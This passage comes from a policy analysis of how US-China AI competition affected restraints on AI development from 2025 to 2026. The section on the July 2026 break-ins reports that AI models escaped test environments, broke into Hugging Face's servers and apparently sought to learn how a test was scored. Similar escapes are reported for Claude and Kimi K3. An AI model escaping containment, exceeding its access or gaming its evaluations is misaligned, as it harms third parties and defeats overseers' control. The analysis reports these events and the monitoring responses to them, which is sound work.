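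In the same speech Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on foreign chips, particularly Taiwan's. He brought up the tariffs well before he mentioned DeepSeek, together with tariffs on steel and medicines, and said their purpose was to bring factories back to the United States. The transcript therefore doesn't support the law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, which treats the threat as his first reaction to DeepSeek.

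David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the clearest argument for deregulation. He wrote on 27 January that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, which it obviously would not. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quoted the post. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies. On 28 January, Sacks told Fox News that the United States was three to six months ahead, as *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported.

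Andreessen's venture capital firm made a similar case on 31 January. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) argued that Biden's order had tried to cap computing power and bar open-source models, and so had limited only America's lead. The order did neither. It asked officials to study the risks and benefits of open models, and it required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. R1 took about one twenty-fifth of that, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. An American company could have trained R1 under the order without reporting anything, so the order is a poor explanation for why a Chinese company got there first.

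Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, drew a different lesson on 28 January. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that China was catching up, and that it would be far worse if China reached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) first. He asked Republicans to help pass legislation and make the necessary investments, but didn't name a bill or an amount. Unlike Lyndon Johnson after Sputnik, he led a minority and could not open hearings.

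A third group wanted tighter export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for stronger limits on the technology DeepSeek relied on. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, wanted the United States to "race faster" and tighten export controls on chips.

Amodei gave the fullest argument for controls in his essay of 29 January. He wrote that cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, because they spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China might smuggle in tens of thousands of chips, but hardly millions, so controls would decide whether China had such systems too or only the United States and its allies did. He wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip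 that was still legal to export.

On the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. R1 could not really settle the dispute because DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the rules covered them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also told Meyer that the controls might need another year or two to have their full effect.

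OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reacted to R1 on 27 January by praising it and promising to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that it would come out around then, so it is hard to tell whether he kept his promise.

On 13 March, OpenAI submitted its requests to the officials writing Trump's AI plan. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, conceded that R1 was at best equal to several American models but argued that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He asked the government to shield AI companies from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, because such laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In return, companies could voluntarily share information with federal officials. OpenAI also wanted to remain free to train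 on copyrighted material, again citing Chinese competition.

Most of these people had wanted the same things before R1. Amodei recalled at the start of the essay that he had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Lehane described OpenAI's proposals as drawn from, or updates to, its *Economic Blueprint*, which the company had published a week before R1. Schumer had spent much of the previous Congress trying to get more money for AI. R1 gave them a stronger argument for an existing request, as Sputnik had for the armed services. None of them suggested the United States slow down, or talk to China about both countries doing so.

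### What R1 cannot have caused

Trump promised to revoke Biden's order more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel it on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise (Fortune, 2024). The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order with a single line in a list of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, covering subjects from climate change to diversity policy.

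Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January. It made American dominance in AI official policy, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The text doesn't mention China or DeepSeek, and the panic of 27 January came too late to have influenced it. R1 had been public for three days, so someone in the White House may well have read about it. But the Republican platform had already promised a new approach to AI, and agencies had frozen their work on Biden's policies after the revocation, according to Fortune (2025).

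Sacks was therefore using R1 to defend a decision that had already been made. Someone who remembers only that R1 came out, the market crashed and the United States dropped its AI safety rules could easily conclude that each event caused the next. Stargate could also be mistaken for a response to the crash, though Trump announced it beforehand.

The main federal restraint on frontier AI had ended before the shock, so the events of late January can't show whether a restraint still in force would have survived them.

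### Was it a Sputnik moment, and did that matter?

CSIS argued against the label partly because the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American chips and both countries drew on each other's published research. Amodei found V3's low cost unsurprising but thought it important that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate it. Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Goodrich thought it was too early to say whether the label fit.

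Commentators could reject the label and still call for action. The CSIS analysis concluded that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", and that to prevent one the United States should invest in AI infrastructure, encourage open-source development and overhaul its export controls. Someone who agreed with Andreessen would want much the same policies.

A mistaken belief about the gap could still have changed policy. Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, predicted at the time that Trump would not want people to think he had lost America's lead, and that investment would keep growing. There is good evidence that R1 changed how people talked. Worry about China's progress appeared in nearly every submission Just Security reviewed on the AI plan. It is less clear from the main decisions of the following year whether R1 changed policy.

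| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state government devices | Restricts a Chinese product |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence to sell H20 chips to China | Tightens export controls |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops Biden's "diffusion rule", which capped chip sales to most countries | Loosens export controls |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws | Keeps restraints at home |
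| July 2025 | The government agrees to let H20 sales resume | Loosens export controls |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Mostly loosens rules at home |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws and agrees to sales of the stronger H200 chip to China | Loosens both |

The bans on DeepSeek are the clearest effect of R1's release, because few officials had thought about the company before January. Other states followed Texas in banning DeepSeek from government devices, and in February a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed the same for federal devices. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut off AI trade and research with China went much further, but it did not pass. The device bans were mostly meant to protect official data and did nothing to speed up American AI.

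R1 probably helped those who wanted tighter rules on chip sales to China, but not for long. Goodrich reported that lawmakers from both parties had called for limits on the H20 chip after the release. The government imposed one in April and dropped it in July, during trade negotiations with China. Like supporters of the limit, officials who defended the sales appealed to the fear of losing to China, arguing that it should keep depending on American chips instead of developing its own.

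Trump had ordered the Action Plan before the market fell, so R1 could have affected only the plan's contents. Fortune (2026) described the plan as dismantling many rules on AI research, as one would have expected from the January order even without R1. The plan's support for open-weight models looks more like a response to DeepSeek, though Meta and others had lobbied for such support for years.

Schumer's request for public investment had little success. Trump's 2026 budget proposal spared AI but would have cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, by more than half. Education and research got nothing like the money that followed Sputnik. Most of the new spending on AI came from companies.

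R1 may have had more effect on a restraint companies had placed on themselves. OpenAI had kept the parameters of its main models private since 2019, at first partly because it feared misuse. On 31 January Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August it released two. Commercial pressure is enough to explain the shift, and the models were not OpenAI's best. Still, of all the reactions to R1, this comes closest to a developer loosening a limit because a rival had ignored it.

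### The fight over state AI laws

State laws were the main American restraints on AI left after January 2025, and the attempt to block them is that year's best test of the pressure to abandon restraint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) predicted in March that OpenAI's preemption request would set off the year's most important debate on AI policy. In May the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead.

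Seventeen Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and children's online safety groups objected to the clause. Senator Ted Cruz, its main backer, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

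The senators were less united than the count suggests. Cruz voted for deletion once the compromise had failed, as did others who liked the idea. The vote also came five months after the shock, when Nvidia's shares were at a record high and few people were still talking about R1. Most of the laws at stake dealt with things like faked images and automated hiring decisions, not the development of frontier models. Supporters in every state could say exactly whom these laws protected, which would be harder to do for a limit on training runs.

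Still, the race argument lost, even though it had a recent and famous example behind it and support from the White House and much of the industry. California even added a restraint in September 2025, with a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December.

Trump then tried to get around Congress. In a December 2025 order, listed as number 14365 in Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order was weaker than the measure the Senate had rejected. Sacks kept arguing for it and told an interviewer in January 2026 that 1,200 different state laws might make America lose the race. By July he had a new example in Kimi K3, a model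 from another Chinese company, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

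## What happened in 2026, when Chinese progress and AI accidents made news together?

On 21 May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing frontier AI models a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, the cancelled order would have given the government 90 days to test a new model before release, compared with 30 in the voluntary order Trump signed on 2 June.

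In May, Trump treated the American lead over China as a reason to avoid a testing rule. In July, when the lead seemed to be disappearing, David Sacks treated its loss as a reason to avoid the same kind of rule. Because the argument can be made whether the United States is ahead or losing its lead, it is a poor guide to which rules would actually cause the country to fall behind.

Sheehan thinks the argument also ignores what happened in China, which has had the world's most extensive AI regulations for four years and largely caught up during that time. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register models meant for the public and ask them thousands of questions on sensitive subjects before release. A model must answer at least 90 per cent "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. Sheehan attributes China's progress mostly to research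 talent, capital and computing power. His evidence is strong against the claim that regulation by itself loses the race. It is less relevant to a halt, because the Chinese tests he describes concern what models produce and when companies may release them, not how capable the models may become.

The American government soon went well beyond the June order. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that officials had spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules or explanations. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Washington think tank Center for American Progress, describes these restrictions as a secret licensing system in all but name.

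These restrictions make the summer of 2026 a better test than January 2025. Trump had revoked the main federal restraint before the panic over DeepSeek R1, but his officials were holding back American models when the next Chinese surprise came.

### How close was Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*, reported that demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking subscriptions.

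K3 did best at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). In blind comparisons on the ranking site Arena, people preferred its work to that of every American model, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it also tied with Sol in Arena's broader text ranking and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks earlier. K3 cost roughly 40 per cent less than its American competitors. The Washington Examiner's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* placed it behind Fable and the latest ChatGPT overall.

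By the next day, a much simpler version was circulating in headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). One analyst quoted in the article expected the release to trigger a "code red" at some companies.

On 23 July two government testing bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, published joint results on K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) compared it with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at such tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the American average on the main test.

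| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known software flaws into working attacks | 32% | 76% on average | 24% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | Not given |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best | Not given |

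CAISI called these results preliminary. All 41 tasks involved one component of the Chrome browser, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in what an ordinary criminal could get from each model may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Still, K3 was far behind the best American systems at the skill that most worried the American government that summer, even though it equalled them at building web pages.

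The official correction came unusually quickly, only a week after the release, but it did not end the alarm. On 27 July, *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, acknowledged that the Commerce Department believed the United States was still ahead, but described American companies as scrambling to catch up.

### Sacks's warning and the calls for a ban

Sacks responded on 17 July. He had given up the title of AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He wrote on X that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, arguing that the rest of the world would not play by American rules. In a statement to Axios he blamed "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning rules written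 in those companies' favour.

He was probably thinking of Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. That weekend he accused Anthropic by name of making the country less competitive and wrote that "woke lobotomized models" were the enemy. Sacks also criticised an analysis of K3 by Dean Ball of OpenAI. When Ball disputed the criticism, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, called Ball a "supreme idiot".

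K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. Congress had not passed Anthropic's proposal, and the informal federal restrictions were about two months old. Those restrictions delayed the release of American models that already existed, so they can hardly explain how Moonshot learned to build a comparable one. Beijing also has its own approval rules, as Sheehan pointed out in June.

Sacks had said much the same before K3. About a week after Trump signed the June order, Sacks warned on television that the United States could lose the AI race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that the country was only six to nine months ahead. Others also linked K3 to their own concerns. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how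 you lose"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars American companies were spending and wanted Congress to investigate.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models was the demand that came closest to becoming policy. White House officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had also used Nvidia chips in breach of export controls. When the weights came out, Feng (2026) noted in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it used.

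Many American technology companies opposed a ban because they used these models themselves. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from Andreessen's firm that about 80 per cent of startups using open models rely on Chinese ones. A ban would also not have stopped people outside the United States from downloading K3. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, adds that a ban could damage safety talks with Beijing. Anthropic wanted a crackdown on distillation but denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models.

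By mid-September the US government had issued a cybersecurity warning about distillation but had taken no action against Chinese models. According to the Center for American Progress, it had exempted them from the testing programme in the June order. Chinese models therefore faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The race argument warns against this situation, but officials had still not lifted the restrictions on American companies.

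### The break-ins of July

In the week after K3's release, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during an internal test. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and they moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. From there they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early accounts said they had stolen the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

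On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests, after a contractor's environment mistakenly allowed internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. The American firm Frontier Security then found that K3 had also escaped from a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

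Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued on 24 July that Washington and Beijing were neglecting the more important news while they argued about who was winning. None of the measures under discussion would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A ban on Chinese models would not have helped, because American models had carried out the break-in on American chips for an American company. Tests before release would have come too late, because the models were still in development.

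The accidents did have political effects, mostly outside the White House. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and members of Congress demanded hearings. On 16 November California sued the company, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The commentary on ChinaTechNews pointed out that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, which was awkward for supporters of a ban.

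The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, one day after Moonshot published K3's weights. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

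Fortune (2026) described the statement as a response to the break-ins. The signatories said they were worried more broadly that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Collecting more than a thousand signatures probably took longer than the week since OpenAI's disclosure, so the idea may well have come first and then spread with the help of the accidents. All the signatories certainly knew about K3 when they asked for a way to slow down.

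### The training pauses and why they ended

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems that let them execute code or use internet-connected tools. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Much of the work had resumed by 18 August, when OpenAI described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

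Anthropic at first said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Both companies gave technical reasons for resuming. OpenAI reviewed its research projects and restarted each one when it met new security requirements. It isolated risky work from the internet and added monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. Anthropic restarted most of its training after installing software to detect and block escape attempts, but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could check them by hand.

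Neither company cited competition, from China or from each other, as a reason. OpenAI acknowledged that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

Competition may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted. Fortune's reporter thought the two companies were trying to appear as safe as possible without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to reassure regulators and investors. But OpenAI kept its largest run paused longer than its routine training, and a company mainly afraid of being overtaken would more likely have restarted that run first.

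Both companies paused work after K3 was already public, which shows that a rival's impressive release does not always prevent a company from slowing down. But they paused only parts of their training, and only for a few weeks. If Sacks was right in June that the American lead was six to nine months, they could lose that much time without being overtaken.

### Anthropic's earlier retreat

Anthropic openly cited rivals in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version contains no such unconditional promise.

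The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described the problem as one of collective action. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

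Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post accompanying the new policy. The company wrote that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve without government help.

So the race argument helped to remove one of the industry's best-known promises to stop, five months before K3 and without any shock. Anthropic had other AI developers in general in mind, not specifically Chinese ones. It also kept a conditional version of the promise, saying it would try to follow stricter industry-wide standards if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. The company was unwilling to slow down alone but open to slowing down with others, which fits its later behaviour. In June, before K3, it urged a global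 pause on development, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), and in August it supported coordinated pacing that outsiders could verify.

### Bessent's argument and the talks with China

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was about to lead the American delegation in talks with China on AI.

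Bessent's reasoning is an argument against a pause by the United States alone, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for an international effort. To answer them, he would have needed evidence that China would refuse to slow down even if the United States did too, or that nobody could verify a Chinese slowdown. According to the Center for American Progress, his remark could mean that Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or that officials were using China as an excuse for a decision they would have made anyway.

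The evidence about Chinese intentions was mixed. At the opening of an international AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Shortly before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV posted two principles for discussing AI with the United States. It said that both sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the Americans should first show that their rules bound their own companies, Anthropic in particular. These principles left room for negotiation but did not include an offer to pause.

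Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The agreement did not commit either country to slow down. The Center for American Progress had hoped that the two governments would at least set up a working group on pacing and define the threats that would justify it.

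Trump's remarks that autumn shifted between accepting and rejecting limits on AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

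In May Trump would not accept even a voluntary programme that might get in the way of the American lead. By the Reuters interview in November, he could accept some limits if they did not leave the country *far* behind. He adopted this lower standard after K3. But one word in an interview is weak evidence, especially as he sounded much less flexible two weeks later.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build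 up American open models. Much like the response to R1, these proposals would restrict a Chinese product and support its American competitors. Four months after K3, the idea of a general ban had narrowed to these measures.

### Did K3 weaken the push for pacing?

The push for pacing grew in the two months after K3. More than 1,300 employees signed a public statement, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Senator Sanders unveiled a bill for a national halt. Officials were still restricting American models in September, but the system is secret, so it is impossible to tell whether they had relaxed it.

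This growth does not prove that K3 had no effect, because the accidents created strong pressure in the opposite direction. For a few days after 16 July, the public knew about K3 but not the Hugging Face break-in. The most vocal people then wanted less regulation, and Nusca compared the mood to the shock over R1. Sacks might have persuaded the administration to drop its informal limits on American releases if no accidents had followed. Without K3, the accidents might also have led Congress to require testing, which it still has not done.

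K3 seems to have given opponents of restraint a new example without changing many minds. Sacks had already made his case in June, and Trump had cited the American lead as an argument against the testing order in May. Bessent could have made the same objection without K3. The weakened order and Anthropic's revised pledge, the setbacks that can most clearly be blamed on competition, also came before K3.

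K3 was also a fairly weak reason to abandon restraint. American companies were pausing because their models had become too good at breaking into computers, and K3 was well behind at that. Many American companies were also happy to use a cheap Chinese model. Sacks would have had a much stronger case if Moonshot had released a model that also led at cyberattacks, in a month without accidents.

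## Do American AI advances create the same pressure in China?

AI built by American-owned companies has startled China at least twice. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both times Chinese officials called for faster development. But after ChatGPT they also wrote binding rules for the new technology and made Chinese companies wait months before opening competing products to the public.

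### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

AlphaGo beat the South Korean player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China and the best player in the world, in all three games. Chinese scholars were once expected to master Go, which probably began more than 2,500 years ago, so the defeats touched national pride.

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo's victories over the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017 were China's Sputnik moment. By his account, more than 280 million Chinese people watched the 2016 match, and "artificial-intelligence fever" took hold overnight. Less than two months after Ke's last game, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to a Quartz report that July,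 two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan.

The timing makes it doubtful that the 2017 match prompted the State Council's AI plan. The plan is dated 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game on 27 May. Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted it, according to *AI Policy and China* by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. They are unlikely to have started from nothing in six weeks. Four government agencies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. In February 2017 the main economic planning agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. By April two of the three largest Chinese internet companies had announced AI laboratories, according to Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title*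 (2017), and Tencent had its own Go program.

The 2016 match is a better candidate because it came 16 months before the plan. But the State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" programme of July 2015. The White House also published a national AI research strategy in October 2016, so Chinese planners could have been responding to American policy as well as to the match.

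Specialists who read the plan when it came out mostly didn't attribute it to a shock. One of DigiChina's translators saw it as a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", and another as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who drafted it. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the plan "much-anticipated" and described it as old-school central planning. None of them was testing Kai-Fu Lee's claim, and AlphaGo could still have helped the drafters win support. AlphaGo probably strengthened a policy that was already on the way, much as Sputnik did for the American education act.

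The public side of the episode was also unlike 1957. Chinese officials attended the first game against Ke, according to Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master* (2017), but the government blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Kai-Fu Lee concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik. He also treats record investment in 2017, when Chinese startups received 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI, as a response to the plan, but more than half the year had passed before the plan came out. Twelve days after its release, DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) already described a boom, with mid-sized companies showing off self-driving cars and chatbot startups filling investors' schedules.

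China had little restraint on AI for AlphaGo to undo. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 China's "Go-Go Era" in AI, a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation.

### After ChatGPT, more money and more rules

By the time ChatGPT appeared, China had begun to regulate AI. Its regulators had finished a set of rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media only days earlier. ChatGPT is therefore a better test than AlphaGo of what happens to Chinese restraints when an American product pulls ahead.

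OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. In late April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders, called for China to develop general-purpose AI and attend to its risks. In May, Shenzhen announced AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025.

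It is hard to tell how much of this spending ChatGPT caused. The United States had cut off sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, which gave the Chinese government a separate reason to spend. Meanwhile, private Chinese AI investment fell by more than 40 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, so a Chinese success may have done more than the American one to increase corporate spending.

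The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final version, published on 13 July, was noticeably softer.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research and development as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve its truth and accuracy |
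| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Remove it promptly and correct the model, with no three-month deadline |
| Users | Companies must check their real identities | No such duty in these rules |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine; existing laws apply |

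Companies and legal scholars had objected that no developer could guarantee truthful output. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final text, including the economic planning agency and the ministries for science and industry. Those agencies are responsible for growth and technology, and the final text has more about encouraging innovation than the draft did.

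The regulators did not relax the rules on political content. Models still had to reflect "core socialist values", and companies whose services could influence public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to everyone until 31 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. For much of that time, the Chinese government was holding back a finished Chinese product while ChatGPT drew worldwide attention. This may be the best example so far of a government keeping a limit on AI releases after a rival's breakthrough.

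The regulators kept the limit in the area the Party cares about most, its control over information, but gave up coverage of research, where a halt would apply. Later Chinese rules reach further. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) lists compulsory labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for AI agents, but none of these caps how capable a model may become.

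### Reactions to American models and to pacing in 2026

Chinese state media showed little alarm about the strongest American models of 2026. On 14 September, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, mentioned OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. It presented this, alongside the break-ins by Claude models, as a safety problem at American companies and did not suggest that China had fallen behind. Two days later, another Global Times report, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), cited Stanford's AI Index to put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. State media have a strong incentive to play down a gap, so these articles are poor evidence of what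 Chinese leaders think in private.

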